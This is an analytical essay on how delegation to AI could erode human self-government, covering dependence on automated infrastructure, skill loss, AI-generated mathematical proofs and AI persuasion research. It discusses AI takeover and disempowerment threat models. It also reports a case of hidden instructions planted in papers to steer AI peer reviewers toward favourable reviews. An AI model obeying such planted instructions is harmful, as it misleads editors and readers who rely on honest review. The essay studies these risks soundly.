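Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This influence corresponds to collective goal-setting. Under Bales's very demanding definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator still determined where society was going, even though almost everybody would have lost the capacity to set goals together. A people can therefore lose its sovereignty long before humanity is disenfranchised.

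Bales discusses a takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, a prospect he considers speculative. The three losses could also happen without a takeover, if AI replaced people in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment.

A society does not lose the ability to govern itself merely by handing work to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

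### A city's water supply

Suppose an AI controller runs the water supply of a city of half a million people. It reads sensors for pressure, flow and chlorine, and adjusts the pumps, valves and chemical doses every minute. An elected council sets the targets.

This city's water network could be staffed or unstaffed. In the staffed version, twenty trained operators work in shifts alongside the controller and take their own water samples. The main valves have handwheels, and every three months the operators run the network by hand for a day. They can supply about two-thirds of normal demand, enough for drinking, washing and the hospitals but not for gardens. In the unstaffed version, the council has dismissed the operators and replaced the handwheels with motors that respond only to the controller. On an ordinary day the taps work equally well in both versions, and the water is probably cheaper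 in the unstaffed one.

Now the council votes to take a fifth less water from the river in dry summers, to protect the fish. In the staffed city, the operators work out that this means lower pressure at night and ask the company that supplied the controller to change the controller's target. If the company refuses, the operators can hold the intake at the new level by hand. In the unstaffed city, only the company can make the change. If it asks for more money than the council has, or says the work will take three years, the fish meanwhile go unprotected and the council has in effect lost the ability to reset that goal.

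Next, a chlorine sensor develops a fault and reads too high, so the controller adds too little chlorine. Operators discover the problem by testing their own water samples. In the unstaffed city, every figure the council sees comes from the same sensors, so it may first hear of the problem from doctors. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening still runs there, but without any people in it.

The controller probably has more variety than the operators in routine work, because it can make thousands of small adjustments that no human team could manage. But if a lorry spilled diesel into the river and the network had no sensor for diesel, an operator could smell it and shut the intake, while the controller in the unstaffed city would keep pumping. Keeping the handwheels there would not help much unless someone still knew which ones to turn.

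The controller's target may also cover only part of what the city wants. If the target is to keep average pressure up at the lowest pumping cost, the controller might let pressure drop in a district on a hill, where pumping costs most. When residents complain, the staffed city's operators can raise the pressure that evening, but the unstaffed city's council can only pass the complaint on to the company.

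The council has the same legal authority in both versions. Voters angry about the water could replace the councillors, but in the unstaffed city the new councillors would have the same controller and no alternative to it.

Shu and Wei's limits are less helpful in this case. Emptying a reservoir during a drought cannot be undone until it rains, so it makes sense to reserve that decision for people. But their ban on direct AI control of critical resources, taken literally, would rule out the controller in both versions of the city, since water is a critical resource. The ban distinguishes the two versions only if "direct control" means control that people cannot override, and the council would have to find out whether they can override it.

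One night a faulty update stops the controller. By morning the staffed city has water at two-thirds of the normal rate, while the unstaffed city has only what is left in its tanks. No AI has seized the water supply, but the council doesn't control it either. If the outage continues, the residents will suffer something close to what Bales calls incapacitation, even though no one has dominated them.

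The staffed city pays for this protection every year, and its operators will sometimes make mistakes the controller would not have made. The unstaffed city could try to hire people again, as Klarna did. But Klarna's jobs were easier to refill, because many people can learn to answer questions about payments. The city would need people who knew its own pipes, and valves they could turn. It would need both before the tanks ran dry, which might take a day.

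## How does useful delegation turn into dependence?

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while keeping the right to take it back. It becomes dependence once taking the task back would be more expensive or disruptive than people would accept. The expense and disruption can grow for years while the service works perfectly well. No council would vote to put its city in the unstaffed city's position, but it could get there through years of sensible savings, such as leaving a retired operator's job empty or scrapping handwheels that nobody had turned since spring.

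### How the way back closes

Suppose two insurers each employ a thousand people to settle claims. One gives its simple claims to an AI system, lowers its prices and wins customers from the other, which then has to do the same or shrink. The system only has to be good enough that customers prefer the lower price, even if the staff settle claims better. As it improves, the insurers give it harder claims too.

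The claims staff then leave or retire, and few people train to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can begin before the AI system works well, because neither companies nor students want to invest in a skill that a machine may soon make worthless. Meanwhile, other organisations adapt to the system. Garages send repair estimates in a format that only software reads. The regulator sees that insurers can settle a claim in an hour and makes an hour the legal limit. By now even an experienced claims handler could not return to the old job, because it no longer exists. An insurer that wanted its human staff back would have to hire and train them, rebuild its forms and persuade the regulator to allow delays, while its competitor did none of this.

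AI has advantages over human workers besides price. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, but has to train every employee separately. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which mostly don't apply to AI. Governments have further reasons to use AI, including rivalry with other states and cheaper administration. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, as long as the government controls them, don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. Officials who refuse orders on principle can limit a ruler's power, so a ruler might welcome replacing them with AI, and everybody else should worry about it.

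*The Silent Consensus*, the Hyperdimensional essay on human primacy, makes a similar argument about companies. Its author, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, first gave it as a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and invest the money better than people can, even people using AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it. If this happened across the economy, markets might come to serve machines as much as people, even though no AI had rebelled and no owner had wanted that result. Ball thinks many people in the industry believe, though few say aloud, that humans will inevitably give up their leading role, and this belief is the "consensus" of his title. He rejects it but admits that a convincing alternative is hard to describe.

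Governments compete for business, as companies do. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a Delaware bill that would allow companies run by an AI system, without directors, managers or employees. Delaware collects about a third of its revenue from the companies registered there, and Texas and Nevada have been luring some of them away. Delaware's Secretary of State has cited the income from AI-run companies as part of the case for the bill. Fasken concludes that some government might pass such a law for the money, even if nobody needed it.

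A company that delegates too much can also lose ground to competitors, as Klarna's return to hiring suggests. The danger of dependence is greater where faults stay hidden for long or the work takes years to learn.

### A thousand caseworkers

A benefits department has no competitor, but it does have a budget. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers handle a million cases a year, or 1,000 each. The department brings in an AI system and lets its staff shrink by 20% a year. Cases grow by 25% a year, because once a decision costs almost nothing, legislators can add new benefits and ask for monthly reassessments instead of annual ones. If the system failed, the remaining staff could handle this share of the work:

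| Years after the system arrives | Caseworkers | Cases a year | Share the staff could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 million | 100% |
| 1 | 800 | 1.25 million | 64% |
| 2 | 640 | 1.56 million | 41% |
| 3 | 512 | 1.95 million | 26% |
| 4 | 410 | 2.44 million | 17% |
| 5 | 328 | 3.05 million | 11% |

Each year multiplies the share by 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64, and 0.64⁵ is about 0.11.

With these invented numbers, the growth in cases reduces the share that staff could handle by exactly as much as the job losses do. Even if the department had kept all 1,000 caseworkers, they could handle only 33% of the load after five years. Protecting jobs would therefore preserve a human fallback only if the department also limited how much work it took on that only the machine could do.

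The department could not recover quickly enough for people who depend on benefits for their rent. It would need about 3,050 caseworkers, more than nine times as many as it had left. If every caseworker could train one recruit a year, and each recruit could train another the year after, reaching that number would take a little over three years, provided that nobody left and the caseload stopped growing.

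The shortfall is less serious if some cases matter more than others. With 11% of its old coverage, the department could still pay the people with no other income, if it knew who they were and had planned for it. The calculation also assumes that the 328 remaining caseworkers are as good at the job as they were five years earlier.

### Out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants that shaped much later thinking on the subject. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching gives the operator no practice, and machines tend to fail when something unusual has happened, so operators lose skill while the job comes to require more of it. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they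 learned from running it by hand, but the next generation will lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, although managers would be most tempted to cut it there.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a similar effect over a much shorter time. They recruited 354 people online and gave each person fifteen fraction problems. Just over half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot for the first twelve. It already had the solutions, so they could ask it for the answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for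 a wrong answer.

The gap in the first trial is probably too large because Liu and colleagues left out anybody who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group but not from the group that could copy the chatbot's answers. They fixed this in a second trial with 667 people by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. This time the figures were 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the chatbot answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

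How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, participants who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test followed immediately, which is too little time for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The trials are therefore weaker evidence that people lose a skill they already had than that they practise less and give up sooner when they receive answers. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it grows or fades with months of use.

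An observational study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more relevant to experienced professionals, because it followed specialists doing their ordinary work. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before they began using AI to spot them, and in about 22% of the examinations they did without AI afterward. Something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop, and the study followed the doctors for only months. If caseworkers lost as much, the department's 11% would be too optimistic.

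A society can also lose a skill without any individual losing it, if experts retire and nobody learns from them. Short trials cannot detect this kind of loss, which takes the longest to repair.

### Being needed

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes this process on the scale of a civilisation. People influence the economy, culture and the state on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also influence all three without trying, because none has ever been able to run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

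In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A person can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because an employer needs her work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose the power to strike and, without large-scale redistribution, much of their purchasing power. Companies might then do better by serving other automated companies than by serving people.

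Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs could spread only from one person to another. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make some models from other companies adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

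States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that relies on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on a citizen army has a reason to extend political rights. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government has to consider that before giving the order. AI could provide the revenue, do the paperwork and supply the force. Citizens might still vote, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring them.

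Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of slaves, but the slaves gained very little from this because they could not withhold their work. Legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Rich democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. But we don't know whether such rights would protect a whole population whose labour wasn't needed, since today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on their children's work.

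Another reason for doubt is that machines have displaced workers for more than two centuries, yet in the long run people have become richer and more capable. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate, and AI may learn to do that as well. This is a forecast, and the history of automation can't show whether it is right.

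The long run can also last decades. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, which argues for a tax on the use of AI, that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. Power looms made weaving more productive, but hand-weavers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. A delay of forty years takes up most of a working life and is long enough for a government to get used to ignoring people.

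### Owners with nothing to decide

In an interview about gradual disempowerment, the podcaster Rob Wiblin asked why people would become poorer if they owned all the AI systems, and therefore the profits. Those who own plenty of shares might not, but most people's main asset is their ability to work. If AI replaced their labor, they would rely on the owners' generosity or on the state.

Owners could also keep the income but lose control. Under the Delaware bill, according to Fasken, a person or another company would provide the capital and have limited liability while the AI manager ran the business by itself. The owner would have a legal right to the profits but might understand little about where they came from. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

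Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and operate, with human shareholders optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be left to hold accountable, since a machine does not fear prison. Milei answered that legal status would make such companies easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

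Milei is right that a state can more easily punish a company it has registered, but the state must also be able to afford any revenue it would lose. A government that got half its revenue from such companies would be very reluctant to dissolve one.

### The oil states

Some governments already rely largely on income from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples rely on oil. A government that doesn't need to tax its people has less reason to listen to them, and it can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a partial preview of what might happen elsewhere if AI companies provided most of the tax revenue.

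Irwin and colleagues take the comparison too far when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are prosperous, and their governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Their citizens do, however, have little say in how they are governed. Saudi Arabia and Oman are therefore more instructive than Venezuela for human sovereignty, because they show that a state can provide for people without answering to them.

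Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more reliant on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money.

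If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the revenue from AI matters as well as how much there is. Institutions matter too. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. The evidence from oil states therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Irwin and colleagues draw. Income that doesn't depend on citizens probably makes it easier for a government to ignore them, especially where they had little power to begin with.

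The comparison may also understate the danger. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but a king with an oil field still needs people to guard it, keep his accounts and police his capital. AI might replace many of those workers.

### Why the three might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can run in either direction. A healthy state might rein in a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state, but a bad economy could also harm the state and culture. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same means of influence, and their profits would pay for more of it.

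Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose wages collapse and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. This gives the government more power over its citizens, who have lost some of their power to hold it in check. Giving voters more direct control would help, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whoever shaped their opinions.

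Ball's remedies have drawn a similar complaint. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of his lecture, reports that he would consider confining knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and objects that this would create a monopoly. Whatever the lecture's merits, the objection has some force, because control would rest with a small group of people rather than the public.

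### Less important, or worse off

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Incomes hold up, but most activity no longer serves people | Automated companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
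| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI systems spread ideas that people cannot follow, or that harm them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters change little | The state treats people as a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand |

The relative form has been compared to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. A population in this condition would see economic growth, low crime and efficient public services, so the usual statistics would not show that anything was wrong.

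Human sovereignty would already be gone at this stage, since people would no longer choose where their society was heading. In the absolute form, people would also face hunger and fear, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction. This form is much more speculative, because it requires people to keep losing influence even after the harm has become obvious, and to be unable to do anything about it by then.

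### Would aligned AI prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating the handover of decisions to AI as a loss. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI system, one that reliably does what its users want, might handle complex problems better and so give users more effective control over their situation. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could itself be a grave mistake.

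The objection is partly right. The benefits department's AI system could warn the minister in the first year that the human fallback was disappearing, which is more than most officials would do. But the minister would still have to find the money for staff who seemed to have nothing to do. An insurer would be worse off, because it would lose customers if it took the same advice and its competitor did not. The guest in Wiblin's interview makes this point, arguing that competition can defeat people even if each has a perfectly aligned personal AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about why people would drift into dependence. Good advice solves the problem if they fail to see it coming, but if they see it and would lose out by stopping alone, they need an agreement that binds their competitors too. AI systems might help them negotiate one, but each system would be working for its own insurer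 or ministry, and not necessarily for the public.

The critique also includes a personal guess that catastrophes of this kind are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. This offers only limited comfort, since extreme concentration of power would also end human sovereignty.

It also suggests that societies could deal with the problems as they emerge. They often do, as Klarna did on a small scale. For the benefits department, the cheapest time to act would be the first year or two, when it could still handle about half its cases by hand. But the system would then be saving money and paying claimants on time, so the minister would have no complaints to show the treasury.

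## Can a society set its own goals when AI does its science and shapes its opinions?

A minister whose department has lost its caseworkers can still want a different benefits system. But to choose one sensibly, she has to know roughly what each option would do, and in a democracy she also needs voters who have made up their own minds about it. AI could come to supply much of that knowledge and shape many of the voters' opinions.

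Knowledge determines which goals make sense. The World Health Organization could set out to eradicate smallpox because scientists knew that the virus infected only people and that a vaccine stopped it. If smallpox had also lived in wild animals, as yellow fever does, the same campaign would never have finished. Chin and colleagues describe how a group can keep choosing goals it cannot reach, or give up after one failure on a goal it could have reached. So whoever tells a society what is possible has considerable influence over its aims, even if elections continue as before.

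Which opinions count as people's own is harder to define, since everyone gets views from parents, newspapers and friends. A workable standard is that people can hear opposing views and find out who is trying to persuade them, and that no single party can steer most people's opinions at once.

### Experts who check each other

Every society relies on experts whose work most people cannot follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. She can watch how they answer each other's objections, see how many other specialists agree with each of them, check their credentials, find out who pays them and compare their past predictions with what happened. She doesn't have to understand the science, but several of these tests depend on other people who do. A credential, for example, is evidence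 of expertise because other specialists examined the person who holds it.

If no human expert could follow an AI system's results, people would have less evidence for judging whether to trust them. They could still consider the system's record and its developer's interests, or ask a second AI system that didn't share the first one's faults. A good record is strong evidence, and most passengers trust aeroplanes on that basis alone. But a record covers only questions whose answers people eventually learned, and a government may need the answer to a question that can't be checked in this way.

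### The 722 manuscripts

This problem has gone furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results and came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

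Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% on 10 October, or about 156 of the 372. The other 216 or so relied at least partly on arguments that no machine had checked, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

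Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a wrong sign and the other two had built on it, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so the checking was not yet independent. Repairs are normal in new mathematics, as Leech and colleagues note, but errors can spread easily in a release whose papers depend on each other. One 62-page manuscript claims that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

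Outsiders have done the most work on the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out, is that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The OpenAI manuscript claims only that none has a real part above 7/8, but that is still far more than anyone had proved before. It has a Lean proof, and somebody outside the company has repeated the check of that proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have also worked through the argument, unlike those of other recent AI proofs, and found that it combines familiar ideas in a surprising way. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the argument, said in October that he believed a second manuscript with a weaker bound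 was correct.

Most of the other manuscripts have received far less attention. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the results and tried to read the solution. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

Checking results could also take far longer than producing them. At three hours each, 372 results take ChatGPT Pro about 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts. If an expert needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take about fourteen years of full-time work. The world's mathematicians could share the work, but only a few people may be qualified to check any one result, and more results might be released before they finish.

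The companies could make this easier. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked them to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the advisory group has since said that its advice on the release did not endorse the results, and that publication was a first step towards human understanding.

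Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced it is correct first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Other experts can't check the proof because they don't have it, which is a much easier problem to fix than a proof they can't understand.

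### What a formal proof settles

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

Machine checking can establish that a proof is correct even if nobody can read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that, within a day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof, and independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several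 checkers. Alpöge had steered the early work, but he wrote in his announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

People therefore don't have to follow an argument to have good grounds for believing it, but they do have to read what it claims to prove. For the quasi-Riemann result, that statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can check it quickly. Other statements are harder to check. If somebody defines a term slightly wrongly, the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems.

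The Lean code may also prove something different from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

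Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. A year later, the new results are much harder to dismiss, but people who know the field still have to determine what was already known. OpenAI released ten results in August 2026 with a formal proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's commentary. Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had gone about it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

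### Where an answer needs an experiment

Most of the science that governments rely on can't be checked the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Lean could confirm that a forecast follows from the equations in a climate model, but somebody has to measure the atmosphere to find out whether those equations describe it accurately.

How well this works depends on how soon measurements arrive. Remi Lam and colleagues reported in 2023 that GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasters can test such a model every day without understanding how it works. But people have to act on a projection of sea level in 2080 before they can test it that way. New drugs fall between the two, since a clinical trial gives a fairly reliable answer but is expensive and takes several years.

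Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, produced much the same result. The test covered only two cases, newer models have appeared since July, and the researchers may have been hard on answers that differed from their own. Still, the agents failed at a part of research that no program could have graded for them.

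Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The exact figures deserve caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and benefits commercially from making Claude look capable. They also cover only one company, whose staff are unusually good at using AI. Even if the real share in August were half as large, it would still have risen very quickly over six months.

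In experimental fields, much of the checking happens through peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal publishes it. AI is straining this process through its use by both authors and reviewers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Some authors now hide instructions in their papers because they expect reviewers to hand the work to a chatbot. The sleuth Nick Brown found one in tiny lettering, the same colour as the graph around it, that asked for "a balanced but ultimately good review". Both cases come from Retraction Watch, whose digest *Weekend reads* (2026) also mentions a conference where hidden prompts were used to catch reviews written by AI.

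One fake reference in 277 papers doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and Topaz's group used AI to catch the fakes. But if AI both writes and reviews a paper, a ministry can learn very little from the reviewer's approval about whether any human expert has understood the work.

### A ministry that cannot check its options

Suppose a health ministry wants a treatment for a new infection. An AI system ranks 5,000 candidate drugs by simulating their effects on the body, in a way that no pharmacologist can follow. The ministry can afford to test five. The trials are a check on the AI's predictions for those five, because if a drug doesn't work, the patients who take it will do no better than those who don't.

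But the ministry's five trials check only the drugs at the top of the list. Suppose fifty of the other 4,995 would have worked better, but the system underrated them because they were old and little studied. If the ministry used one of its trials on a drug drawn at random from the rest, it would have about a 1% chance of picking one of those fifty. It would do better to let pharmacologists choose that drug, as long as some still had enough practice to make a good guess.

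Suppose an AI system advises a ministry to protect a coastal town from rising seas by building a wall rather than moving the town inland. The ministry can't run a trial, and it will have spent the money before it learns whether the system's forecast was right. Engineers could test the system on past floods, but the climate of 2080 may be unlike anything in the records. They could also build a simpler model that people understand, but if the two gave different answers, the minister would have to choose between one she could explain and one that was probably more accurate.

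Some of what the system does in such a case is value judgement rather than science. If it adds up flood damage in money, a flooded villa counts for more than a flooded block of flats. It also has to weigh a flood in fifty years against a tax rise next spring. Voters can settle both questions without knowing any oceanography, provided somebody tells them the system has already assumed an answer. The ministry could then ask for results under several sets of assumptions and publish them all.

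The list of options is harder to deal with. If the system leaves out restoring the salt marsh in front of the town, the minister probably won't consider it. Even a fair public vote between the wall and the move would then exclude a choice that many residents might have preferred.

Ministers have always relied on advisers to set out their options, and economists have persuaded many governments to adopt bad policies. But an opposition party could hire its own economists. It can do the same with AI only if it has access to an independent system of similar quality.

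### How persuasive AI is

A society's choices also depend on what its people want, and AI has become good at changing what people say they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI system or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

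AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders in every comparison, even though they were strong competition. They included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
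|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. It didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. (The last row compares them only with AI in the same experiment.)

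AI seems to be more persuasive mainly because it says more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

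In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21p over the control group, and professional canvassers by about 7p. AI therefore affected people's behaviour as well as their survey answers, although giving up 21p is easier than changing one's vote.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a new donation had also disappeared. The participants were paid to sit through a conversation with a stranger, whereas someone who gets an unwanted campaign message can close it. A friend or a family doctor might also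 be more persuasive than a debater.

### Helping people to decide together

AI's skill with words can also help a group work out what it thinks. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reads each member's written opinion on a political question and drafts statements for the whole group. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

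Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) tested a more modest use of AI in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat, where an AI assistant suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase a message before the user sent it. Participants said the conversations went better, and nobody's view of gun control changed noticeably. This may be the more reassuring result for self-government, because the assistant improved the discussion and left participants to reach their own conclusions.

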